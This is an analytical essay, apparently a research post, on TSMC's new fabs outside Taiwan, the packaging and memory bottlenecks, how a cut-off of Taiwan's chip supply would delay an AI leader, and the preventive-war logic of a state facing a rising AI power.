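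TSMC has changed its plans for the second Kumamoto fab. In 2024 it planned to use 6 and 7 nm processes there. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* shows that the fab was already under construction in October 2025, when Wei said the schedule still depended on demand. By April 2026 TSMC had switched the fab to 3 nm, with production from 2028, according to the news agency Focus Taiwan, and in October Wei confirmed that date. The fab will be able to make chips of the Vera Rubin generation.

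| TSMC fab | Process | Planned wafers a month | Status in late 2026 | Volume production | AI processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | 20,000 | Running | Since late 2024 | Yes |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nm | About 30,000 | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 | Yes |
| Arizona 3 | 2 nm | Not announced | Equipment from September 2027 | No firm date | Yes |
| Arizona 4 and 5 | 2 nm or newer | Not announced | Early construction work | No date | Yes |
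| Kumamoto 1 | 12 to 28 nm | 55,000 | Running | Since late 2024 | No |
| Kumamoto 2 | 3 nm | Not announced | Under construction | 2028 | Yes |
| Dresden | 12 to 28 nm | 40,000 | Under construction | End of 2027 | No |

Three other companies want to make the most advanced chips outside Taiwan. Intel put its 18A process, which competes with TSMC's newest generations, into mass production in Arizona in 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Samsung is building a 2 nm factory in Taylor, Texas, and in July 2025 signed a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's next AI chip there. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state backing, produced its first working 2 nm transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027.

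All three could in principle make AI chips, but customers cannot move to them quickly because a design for one company's process does not work on another's. Wei told analysts in July that a customer needs about five years to learn a new supplier's technology, test it and bring it to high volume. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a designer that starts to adapt its chips to Intel or Samsung only after a cut-off would still get little help from them in the first years. Rivals protect the leader mainly when customers have signed contracts with them before a crisis, as Tesla did.

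TSMC may also build more plants in the United States than the 12 it has announced. Wei said in October that TSMC was looking at sites in Texas. TSMC was also discussing Terafab, a fab that Elon Musk plans to build, and insisted on operating any shared plant.

### From an Arizona wafer to a working chip

TSMC has to send the Blackwell processors it makes in Arizona to Taiwan, where its CoWoS packaging plants join them to high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. The chips can go to a data centre only after this step. If Taiwan were cut off, the packaging would stop and the processors made in Arizona would pile up unused.

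The first Arizona fab could make the processors for over a quarter of the world's new AI computing power in late 2026, if it made nothing else. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. If 50 of these work, 20,000 wafers a month provide a million processors, each worth roughly one H100-equivalent or slightly more. At the growth rates estimated above, buyers will then receive about 3.7 million H100-equivalents a month. The fab could also make about three times as many processors as are needed to replace failed chips worldwide, even if 9 per cent of installed chips failed every year.

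Making only AI chips would mean taking the fab's capacity away from Apple and AMD, which would be as hard politically as taking chips from cloud customers. But the calculation shows that the number of advanced wafers is not the main obstacle, since a government could accept fewer new phones and PCs for a year.

Packaging is the main obstacle. In July Wei described TSMC's packaging capacity as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", so no other plants have the spare capacity to take over the work of the Taiwanese ones. TSMC is in the early stages of planning its own packaging plants in Arizona, which Deutscher reports will take up at least two of the 12 buildings. *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government approved $20 billion in July 2026 for a wafer fab and a packaging plant in Arizona.

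Amkor, an American packaging company that works with TSMC, broke ground on a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and aimed to start production early in 2028. Until then, an AI chip that needs CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, depends on Taiwan even if TSMC makes its processor in Phoenix. If a cut-off of supply from Taiwan began in 2027, the Phoenix fab could store its processors and Amkor could package them a year later, which would recover part of the loss.

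Intel may offer an earlier way around this. Its packaging method, EMIB, connects the dies through small silicon bridges in the base of the package, so it does not need the large silicon layer that CoWoS uses. Intel does some of this work in New Mexico. Wei said he welcomed the newest version, because customers who get more packaging elsewhere will buy more wafers from TSMC. But a designer has to plan a chip for EMIB from the start. Wei also said in October that only TSMC could mass-produce the largest packages, which cover five times the area that a lithography machine can expose in one step.

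The memory supply depends more on South Korea than on Taiwan, so a cut-off limited to Taiwan would leave most of it intact, though a wider war in the region might not. Micron, the American supplier, made its high-bandwidth memory mainly in Japan and Taiwan as of 2025. SK Hynix plans to stack memory dies in Indiana from 2028, but the dies will still come from Korea. The United States will not have a complete supply chain for AI chips until memory makers also produce the dies there in volume.

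### Taiwan is expanding too

Capacity must grow faster abroad than in Taiwan for new foreign fabs to reduce the share of production that a cut-off in Taiwan would stop. So far TSMC is adding more at home. In October it planned to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad.

The schedules for individual processes show the same pattern. TSMC began mass production of 2 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2025, several years before any of its fabs abroad will make them. It expects to more than double its yearly 2 nm capacity in 2027. It has also announced four new 3 nm fabs. Two are in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and will start production in the first half of 2027 and of 2028. The others are in Arizona and Kumamoto. TSMC is also converting older equipment in Taiwan to 3 nm.

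In July 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that American capacity would not match TSMC's in Taiwan. He was responding to Trump, who had said the United States could have half of the chip market by the time he leaves office. ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports that Kung counted 16 planned fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and said of the American ones, "it won't be that many." Two weeks later TSMC announced the extra $100 billion that brought the Arizona total to 12 plants.

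Kung's prediction still looks much safer than Trump's. The 12 plants include the one already running, while Taiwan's new plants add to those it already has. On the current schedule, at most three Arizona fabs will be in production when Trump's term ends in January 2029. Both men also had motives for their forecasts, since Kung was responding to worries that Taiwan was losing its silicon shield and Trump was promoting the investment. Plant counts are a poor measure because the buildings differ in size and some only do packaging.

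In April 2025, when the plan for Arizona was $165 billion, TSMC expected the site eventually to hold about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2 nm and newer processes. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, in January 2026 the company still expected to have a significant share of its 2 nm capacity in the United States and to keep Taiwan as its main base. The extra $100 billion should raise the American share, but TSMC has also expanded its plans in Taiwan.

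Taiwan's government wants to keep the newest processes on the island. In late 2025 officials described a rule that lets TSMC use abroad only technology at least two generations behind its most advanced in Taiwan. The government also reviews large investments abroad, including the $20 billion for Arizona. These powers let it slow the move of production abroad without blocking it entirely.

The rule matters less for AI than it may seem. TSMC says that A14, due to enter mass production in 2028, will use 25 to 30 per cent less power than the 2 nm process at the same speed, or run 10 to 15 per cent faster at the same power. A leader whose fabs were one generation behind would therefore need up to about 40 per cent more electricity for the same work. This would be a handicap where power is short, but a far smaller one than losing most of the new chips. AI chips also do not normally use the newest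 process.

### How much a partial cut-off takes away

So far the simple model has assumed that all deliveries stop. Now suppose that a cut-off stops a share f of the production of new AI chips and the rest grows as planned. With normal supply, the installed base K would gain K × (Gᵗ − 1) in t years, where G is its yearly growth factor. If only the share 1 − f of those chips arrives, the base after t years is

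K × [1 + (1 − f) × (Gᵗ − 1)]

If a leader whose chip base normally triples every year loses half of its new chips, tripling the base takes about 1.5 years. If it loses nine-tenths, tripling takes about 2.8 years. The leader from the earlier example, which has 30 million H100-equivalents and needs 270 million, would get there in two years with normal supply. It would need about two years and seven months if it lost half of its new chips, and four years if it lost nine-tenths.

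The next table uses the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year.

| Share of production lost (f) | Computing power after 1 year, compared with normal supply | After 2 years | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38% | 15% | No limit |
| 90% | 45% | 23% | 2.4 years |
| 70% | 57% | 40% | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 69% | 57% | 9 months |
| 30% | 82% | 74% | 4 to 5 months |

The last column shows the largest effect of diversification. A complete stop delays the leader for as long as it lasts. If some production survives and keeps growing, the delay levels off, however long the cut-off continues. After enough time nearly all of the leader's chips are ones that arrived during the cut-off, so its base approaches a fixed fraction, 1 − f, of what it would have been. The leader is then behind by the time it takes to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is

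delay = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln G

Faster growth shortens this delay. Losing nine-tenths of production causes a delay of at most 2.1 years at threefold growth, compared with 2.4 years at 2.6-fold growth. By contrast, faster growth increases the loss from a short, complete stop in production.

These figures depend on the surviving plants growing on schedule during a crisis, although they would compete with everyone else for equipment, engineers and parts. They also depend on the surviving share staying the same. That share could rise if TSMC and its customers moved everything they could to the plants still running, or fall if those plants depended on Taiwan for supplies or for developing new processes. Like the simplest version, the model leaves out chip failures and better software.

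The most doubtful assumption is that f is the same for every step of production. A finished chip needs a processor, packaging and memory, so the scarcest sets the surviving share. At the end of 2026, more than a quarter of the processors might survive a cut-off in Taiwan if the leader devoted the Arizona fab to AI. But nearly all the packaging would stop, so the overall loss would be close to 100 per cent. Even the 90 per cent row of the table is probably optimistic for most types of AI chip. The loss should start to fall when Amkor's plant opens. If packaging and memory keep pace with the fabs and Arizona reaches its 30 per cent share, f will be about 0.7 and the delay at most 15 months, but that is unlikely before the 2030s.

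The United States can do better than these world averages because it can keep whatever its own plants make. It receives about 72 per cent of new computing power. If a tenth of world production survived, all of it in the United States, and none was exported, the country would lose 86 per cent of its normal supply instead of 90. If 30 per cent survived under the same conditions, it would lose 58 per cent instead of 70, and its longest delay would fall from 15 months to 11.

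Giving priority to AI chips could help much more. If Arizona held 30 per cent of the newest capacity and the four largest designers still took only about 11 per cent of leading-edge wafers, the site could make all their processors, but it would make fewer chips for phones and PCs. SemiWiki reports that TSMC wants Arizona to become a "gigafab" cluster, TSMC's term for a site that makes more than 100,000 wafers a month. By the same arithmetic as for the first fab, 100,000 wafers would yield about 5 million processors a month, more than the world buys now. But AI's share of wafers is rising and may well pass 30 per cent before TSMC completes the site.

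The fabs may also come too late for the period when a cut-off matters most. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expects AI coding to be fully automated by about mid-2028. Arizona will have two or three working fabs and little packaging capacity by then, so a cut-off would still remove nearly all new computing power, as the simulation of lost chip production assumes.

### American soil and allied soil

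A fab in Arizona is largely out of the threatening state's reach. China's threats against Taiwan are credible partly because China can put pressure on the island without attacking the United States. To threaten a fab in Phoenix, Beijing would have to threaten American territory and risk retaliation. A distant nuclear state would face the same risk.

Taiwan still has influence over TSMC's plants in Arizona, because TSMC develops most of its new processes in Taiwan and needs the Taiwanese government's approval for large transfers of money. To put pressure on Washington, Taiwan could hold back the next generation of technology. But it could hardly stop the fabs already running, because the American government could take control of them, and they could go on making 3 nm chips for years without Taiwan's help.

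Fabs in allied countries are less exposed than those in Taiwan, but they give more governments a say in who gets the chips. A war over Taiwan would probably directly affect Japan, where the Kumamoto fabs are. The Japanese government has paid a large part of the cost of the first Kumamoto fab, and in a worldwide shortage it would probably want Japanese buyers to get the second fab's output first. The leader should therefore not count all of Kumamoto's 3 nm chips as its own.

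Japan is still unlikely to use the fab as a threat. It depends on the United States for its defence, and the Dutch government's experience with ASML suggests that such allies give in to American pressure more often than they exert pressure themselves. South Korea also relies on American protection, but it has more leverage. If production in Taiwan stopped, two Korean companies would make most of the remaining high-bandwidth memory, which every surviving fab and packaging plant would need, and the United States could not replace that supply for years.

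How much influence each government gains depends on whether its plants duplicate others or perform a step that no other country can. If three countries each made a third of all AI chips from start to finish, any one of them could take away only a third of the supply, which would delay the leader by at most five months at current growth rates. If each performed a different step, any one could stop all production. TSMC's 3 nm fabs in Tainan, Phoenix and Kumamoto are starting to duplicate one another, but packaging and memory remain concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea. A packaging plant in Arizona would therefore now do more for the leader's security than another fab there.

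## Rebuilding chip production with the help of AI

New plants abroad reduce the production lost in a cut-off. How long the loss lasts depends on how quickly the leader can rebuild, and the fourth premise is that AI will make rebuilding much faster than it has been so far.

If production resumes at its old level and growth rate, the installed base follows its old path, late by the length of the stop, as the simple model showed. At the current 2.6-fold annual growth, resuming at half the old level adds up to nine months to the delay, while resuming at twice the old level lets the leader recover up to nine months.

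Restoring the supply of AI chips is a much smaller task than rebuilding Taiwan's whole chip industry. By the earlier estimate for TSMC's first Arizona fab, 20,000 wafers a month yield about a million H100-equivalents. About four fabs of that size could match the 3.7 million a month that buyers receive in late 2026, provided packaging plants and memory makers kept up.

### How long a new fab takes

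The industry built about 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that they took an average of 682 days, almost two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Newer figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs, also include permits and design. Its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts the total for Taiwan at 19 months, and Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's figures for other regions.

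| Region | Construction start to production, 1990–2020 (VerWey) | Permits and design before construction (Exyte) | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 20 months | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | 21 months | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| China | 23 months | – | – | – |
| Europe (VerWey includes the Middle East) | 23 months | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
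| United States (VerWey: all the Americas) | 24 months | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| South-East Asia (Exyte: Singapore and Malaysia) | 26 months | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |

American fabs have become slower to build, which long-run averages obscure. They took 22 months in the 1990s and 30 months in the 2010s, when Taiwan's took about 21 months.

A fab that has started production is still far from full output. In China and Taiwan, fabs start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, compared with typically 24 months in the United States and Europe, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply*. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* reports that East Asian fabs have reached volume production after 28 to 32 months. The two publications do not cover the same fabs, but together their figures suggest that a year or more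 passes between the first wafers and volume production.

A new American fab with no special treatment would therefore take more than four years from the first permit application. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about that long, from its announcement in 2020 to volume production in late 2024. That included a one-year delay, according to TrendForce, which found that Intel's Ohio plant and Samsung's Texas plant had also fallen behind their original targets.

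Governments have built industries quickly in emergencies without AI. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares several such cases. In the closest ones, including American fighter planes and Soviet tanks in the Second World War, the yearly growth factor of production rose 1.4 to 2.2 times. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and huge government funding. The rubber case is the nearest parallel to a country that has lost its supply of a vital material and must make its own.

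### What AI could shorten, step by step

Permits to build a large fab in the United States can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 study by the president's science advisers cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. AI could draft the paperwork, but a government in a crisis could waive most of it.

Construction itself takes 11 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan. American crews do not build around the clock, and many have never built a fab. AI could help inexperienced crews by planning the work and guiding them through it. Planning matters because a large fab holds about 2,000 machines, each with some 50 connections for power, gases and chemicals, according to Semiconductor Digest. If AI brought American projects up to Taiwan's speed, it would save 19 of the 38 months. Taiwan already builds that fast, so this saving is clearly possible,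 but any larger one is a forecast.

Robots could also work through the night, but few can do such work yet. AI models can now control robot arms that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Denain and Rivière find that buyers wanted most of them for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work. The world's supply of reducers, the precision gears between a robot's motors and its joints, would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year.

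**Lithography and other machines.** Equipment makes up over 80 per cent of a fab's cost, and some of it has a single maker. ASML (2026) can make about 65 standard extreme ultraviolet machines this year, over 50 per cent more than it shipped in 2025. It plans to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and in July it was looking into another 30 per cent increase for 2028, to about 110. By October it expected that this would still not meet demand, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

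A country rebuilding its chip production would join that queue, but it could probably move ahead because a halt in Taiwan would free the machines that ASML had promised to Taiwanese fabs. AI chips also take only a small share of leading-edge wafers, so a government that prioritized them would need far fewer machines than TSMC had lost. The Dutch government would have some influence over where the machines went, although it has tended to yield to American pressure.

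Surviving fabs can raise output more quickly by buying ASML upgrades that let their installed machines process more wafers. Strong demand for these upgrades lifted ASML's service and upgrade sales to €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

ASML also has a partnership with the French company Mistral AI to put AI into all of ASML's products. The aim, as quoted in TipRanks' *ASML reports Q3 EPS EUR 5.49 vs. EUR 5.28 last year*, is to make the machines perform better and produce more, but the quoted statement gives no measured gain.

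**Materials.** Fabs need very pure wafers, gases and light-sensitive coatings, which only a few companies in the world sell. VerWey suggests stockpiling some of them, although many have a limited shelf life. VerWey also notes that making more of them at home would often require new mines or refineries, which need their own permits. AI might propose substitutes, but a fab would have to test each one on real wafers before relying on it.

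TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, 87 per cent of them in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. Much of their skill is tacit. An experienced engineer, for example, recognises a failing machine by signs that no manual lists. After an earthquake TSMC's staff could help to rebuild, but in a war many of them might be unable to leave Taiwan. AI that had learned from a company's records could pass on some of their knowledge, but not what was never written down.

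The yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Engineers raise it by changing the process, running wafers through hundreds of steps and measuring the result, and each round takes weeks or months. AI can choose better changes and spot patterns in the measurements, so engineers learn more from each round, but it cannot make the wafers go through the steps much faster. Suppose reaching a good yield takes six rounds of two months each. If AI doubled what engineers learned from each round, they would need three rounds, which would take six months instead of a year.

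**Chip design.** TSMC estimates that a chip designer needs about five years to move to another manufacturer. AI could probably shorten the design work more than any physical step, because engineers describe a chip's logic in code and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing code by hand. Trial wafers and testing would then take up most of the remaining time.

Current evidence supports a modest version of the claim that AI can speed up the rebuilding of chip production. AI already does work similar to chip design. For buildings, machines and yields, there are plans and plausible ways AI could help, but few public measurements of the time it saves.

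### The industrial explosion

A much stronger version relies on AI that does not exist yet. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the think tank Forethought that they themselves call rough, argue that AI could start a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would rise about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs.
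2. Robots replace the human workers and can make everything they need, including more robots.
3. Machines on a microscopic scale build things, much as bacteria multiply faster than large animals do.

The second stage matters most for chip factories, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate its speed in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines, so it could in theory reproduce its own equipment in about two years. Skilled AI management might cut that time by half or more. The second compares a robot's cost with its earnings. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because new factories are expensive to build quickly, then shorten it again to allow for cheap AI labour.

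Both methods suggest an initial doubling time of about a year, although elsewhere in the same note the first doublings take "a few years". The growth rate would double after every one to five doublings, and the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from better data. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it used most of its output to expand. He finds that the economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. He assumes no new technology except AI that can do any human job, and he thinks current systems are not close to that.

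For a country that has just lost its chip factories, the early pace of industrial growth matters more than its eventual speed. In Binder's account, total output would take several years to double the first time, because the economy has few robots and too few machine tools to build them quickly. Electricity generation would take four years to double. Denain and Rivière reach similar conclusions about the start. If demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, they think makers would spend most of 2028 building factories and could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to begin after AI has sped up its own development, and to run more slowly than that speedup.

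### Averages and bottlenecks

The economy as a whole can double while one product stays scarce. Binder replies to this kind of objection that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers from the other tasks could move to that one. His reply works for tasks newcomers can learn, but less well for running an extreme ultraviolet machine and not at all for making one, since only ASML and its suppliers know how.

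He also finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would hardly slow growth, because they make up a small part of total output. That holds only if someone can supply them at the higher price. In a cut-off, the missing chips may be the ones that AI managers and robots need. The leader could still direct a great deal of work with its installed chips, but any chips it used to run construction sites would be unavailable for AI research.

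Chipmaking capacity can grow. ASML expects its shipments of extreme ultraviolet machines to rise by more than half in 2026. Enough money and urgency can ease a bottleneck, and capable AI would increase both the ability to expand production and the urgency of doing so.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper on how states might behave in a race for advanced AI, accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding supplies, but predicts that superpowers will develop domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". The paper's summary gives no date or calculation. The claim is plausible for fabs that use foreign machines, since Arizona took a little over four years to produce its first chips in volume. It is doubtful for packaging and memory, which still depend mainly on Taiwan and South Korea. For lithography machines there is no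 comparable evidence, and a supply chain that depends on ASML is not fully domestic. If the Netherlands refused to sell, a superpower would have to create its own version of machines that took ASML decades to develop, and only very capable AI could shorten that to a handful of years.

### Five years or eighteen months

Restoring production could take five years even without unusual bad luck. An American fab takes 38 months before it can start processing wafers, and reaching volume production takes another year or more. Another delay like the one in Arizona would bring the total to about five years.

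Rebuilding chip production in eighteen months is possible today only with a head start. TSMC's second Arizona fab will need less than a year to go from its first equipment to volume production, so a leader could meet the deadline if it had a finished building, machines diverted from other customers, a process that already works elsewhere, and packaging. Starting from bare ground, eighteen months is faster than any country now builds. Taiwan takes 19 months, not counting the ramp to volume production, so AI would have to shorten several steps at once.

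If the installed base would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, an eighteen-month stop in production would leave the leader with 24 per cent of the computing power it would have had without the stop. If growth had already slowed to 1.4-fold a year, the leader would have 60 per cent after eighteen months and 19 per cent after five years.

Better software reduces the delay in both cases. The next table applies the earlier software assumptions to the same leader, which has 30 million H100-equivalents and needs 270 million. In the two slow cases, software progress speeds up again once new chips arrive.

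| Software during the cut-off | Delay with an 18-month restoration | Delay with a five-year restoration |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 18 months | 5 years |
| Slows sharply | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| Slows moderately | 13 months | 2.4 years |
| Continues at 3.5-fold a year | 8 months | 10 months |

Fast rebuilding saves about three years for a leader whose software progress depends heavily on new chips, but two months for one whose software improves regardless, because that leader reaches its goal after 21 months with the chips it already has. The fourth premise therefore matters most if the more pessimistic researchers are right about software.

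### Which comes first

Either the AI that speeds up rebuilding exists before the cut-off, or the leader must develop it with the chips that survive, during the shortage it is supposed to end.

Suppose the leader's goal in the example is an AI that can halve the remaining rebuilding time, and that rebuilding without it takes 60 months. If the AI exists on the first day, the fabs are rebuilt after 30 months. If the leader still has to develop it and software keeps improving 3.5-fold a year, the AI arrives after 21 months and the fabs are rebuilt after about 40. With a moderate slowdown in software progress, the AI arrives after about 40 months and the fabs are rebuilt after about 50. With a sharp slowdown, developing the AI on the surviving chips alone would take about 77 months, so the fabs would be rebuilt without its help before it arrived.

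Even these figures are optimistic about how much AI would help. They assume that AI can halve the time taken by every remaining step, including the wait for machines and the rounds of trial wafers, and that the leader diverts no chips from research to run the rebuilding.

If a cut-off began in late 2026, AI could write code and plan projects, but there would be hardly any robots to carry out the plans. Rebuilding would therefore proceed at roughly the speed of the best human builders, at least for the first two or three years. A cut-off that began after AI could direct construction and run factories would end sooner, but by then the leader would need fewer new chips to finish its AI programme, so fast rebuilding would mainly limit the economic loss.

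## The closing window and the pressure to act early

New fabs, faster rebuilding and a larger installed base of chips should all make a cut-off less harmful to the leader. A threatening state can foresee this, so if it ever means to use the threat, it has a reason to do so before the threat loses force. The years just before its leverage runs out could therefore be more dangerous.

### When the window opens and closes

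The window opens when a state has enough reason to make the threat and the leader believes that state would carry it out. It closes when cutting off the leader's chip supply would no longer hurt it enough to change its behaviour. Carrying out the threat would be expensive, since a year-long blockade of Taiwan might cost China about 9 per cent of its GDP. Few governments would accept that loss over an ordinary dispute, and Washington would not believe one that claimed it would. A government might accept it to avoid ending up at the mercy of a leader with far stronger AI.

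That fear depends on evidence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that policymakers have no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss the danger as science fiction. This lowers the risk of preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Evidence of the AI leader's progress is also hard to get. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that satellites can show how big a data centre is but not how capable the AI inside it is.

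The dates that set each end of the window are also uncertain. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. At the other end, Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), does not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the 2030s and assumes that armies and economies will need more than a few years to absorb it. He uses the term for AI that does a broad range of complex tasks better or more efficiently than people and can improve itself.

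| Date | Developments that could prompt a threat | The leader's dependence on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Xi Jinping's deadline for China's army to be ready to invade Taiwan; Communist Party congress late in the year | Second Arizona fab starts volume production |
| 2028 | Elections in Taiwan and the United States; one forecaster's median date for fully automated AI coding | Amkor's Arizona packaging plant due to open |
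| 2030 | | Earliest date for meaningful independence, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick |
| 2030s | Earliest date for AGI, according to Mueller | Arizona might hold 30 per cent of TSMC's newest capacity |

If AI develops quickly, the window could close within months of opening. In Gan's model, a halt in chip supplies would delay the leader by about 14 months if it came on the day AI takes over all coding, but by about one month if it came a year later. Beijing could use up that year if it needed six months to become sure of what was happening inside American companies and negotiations took another six.

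If AI develops slowly, convincing evidence might not appear until the 2030s, when chips made in Arizona could limit the delay from an attack to about 15 months. Whether AI develops quickly or slowly, the threat is strongest before there is evidence to justify carrying it out. The danger is greatest at a pace between the two. If coding were automated in 2028 but the last stage then took several years, Beijing would have both the evidence and time to act on it while most advanced packaging was still in Taiwan.

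This mismatch mainly affects threats meant to slow or restrain the leader's AI. A state that only wants lower tariffs doesn't need evidence about superintelligence, and the economic harm from cutting off the chip supply may keep growing.

### Why a weakening state may act early

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why two rational governments may fail to avoid a preventive war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so some division of whatever they dispute should suit both better than war. The side that is growing stronger doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions for peace. But it may be unable to secure peace this way, because no authority above states enforces agreements, and once the rising side is stronger it can demand better terms than it promised.

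In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States did not expect Iraq to invade American territory, but it feared that Iraq would control enough oil to drive hard bargains.

Applied to chip factories, the argument has four premises:

1. The leader will soon be able to impose much better terms than it can today.
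2. A cut-off now would limit that change, and a later one would limit it less.
3. The leader cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.
4. A cut-off would cost the threatening state less than the change would.

If all four hold, the threatening state does best to act early, even though both sides would prefer a deal that somebody could enforce.

An example adapted from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how this works. Suppose everything the two states dispute is worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning it all, and the war would destroy a tenth of it. Each therefore expects 45 from fighting, so they can avoid war with any division that gives both at least 45.

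Suppose AI will soon raise the leader's chance of winning to 90 per cent. The leader could then expect 81 from a war and would accept no less in a negotiation, which leaves the other state at most 19. That state can expect 45 if it fights now, so it fights. With these costs, it prefers to fight now whenever the leader's chance will soon rise by more than about 11 percentage points.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the leader's chance rises by two points a year for 20 years, and both states value next year's benefits 5 per cent less than this year's. The leader can keep the peace by giving the other state about 79 per cent of the benefits in the first year and less in each later year. If its chance rises by more than about three points a year, even all of the first year's benefits would not be enough. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make peaceful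 bargains collapse in several kinds of conflict, including preventive wars and wars over strategic territory.

A cut-off can limit the shift in power without a war over everything at stake. Suppose a cut-off now would hold the leader's future chance of winning a war to 60 per cent instead of 90, and the threatening state would lose 15 by imposing it. The leader would then expect 54 from a war, so the threatening state could keep 46, or 31 after subtracting its loss from the cut-off. Without the cut-off, it could keep only 19.

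The leader also wants to avoid the cut-off, which would reduce its share from 81 to 54. If it promised the threatening state 35, both would gain. But once its AI had raised its chance to 90 per cent, the leader could take back the difference. Immediate transfers, such as chips, are therefore worth more to the threatening state than promises, if the leader can't later reverse their effect.

So far we have assumed the threatening state is certain that the leader's AI will transform the balance of power. If it is wrong, it loses 15 from a cut-off and gains nothing. The next table shows how confident it must be for a cut-off to be worth that loss.

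| Reduction in the leader's future chance of winning | Benefit to the threatening state if the AI advance comes | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 27 | 56% |
| 25 points | 22.5 | 67% |
| 20 points | 18 | 83% |
| 15 points | 13.5 | Never worth it |

As the leader adds chips and fabs, cutting off chip production achieves less, so the threatening state must be more confident that the advance is coming before it acts. In this example, the window opens only if evidence of the advance builds up faster than the required confidence rises. The numbers are invented, but the same comparison applies to any real case.

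History supports the theory only in part. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. He thinks it made German leaders more willing to run risks that had other causes.

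Fear of decline is also not enough to start a war without some hope of success. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, write in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2025) that governments might "roll the iron dice" if they believe that AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, and that force can prevent this without a general war that might destroy them anyway. In the example, war would stop being worthwhile if it destroyed more than about 29 per cent of what was at stake, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than that.

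### China's shrinking opportunity

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick apply this reasoning to China and call American reliance on Taiwan's fabs a possible "shrinking window of opportunity". Once TSMC's plants abroad can meet more of American demand without Taiwan, military action against the island will do less to slow American AI. China would therefore gain most by acting while it could still catch up or pull ahead. They also see political reasons for China to act in the same years. The party congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader, and in 2028 Taiwan's voters may re-elect a president whom Beijing has called a "peace destroyer".

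In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Ben Thompson argues that China has been able to wait because its military and industrial advantages over Taiwan and the United States grow every year. In his view, waiting would no longer be prudent if the United States developed AI that matters in war while China was cut off from the best chips. In January 2026 he went further, arguing that a decisive American lead in AI would make removing TSMC China's best option.

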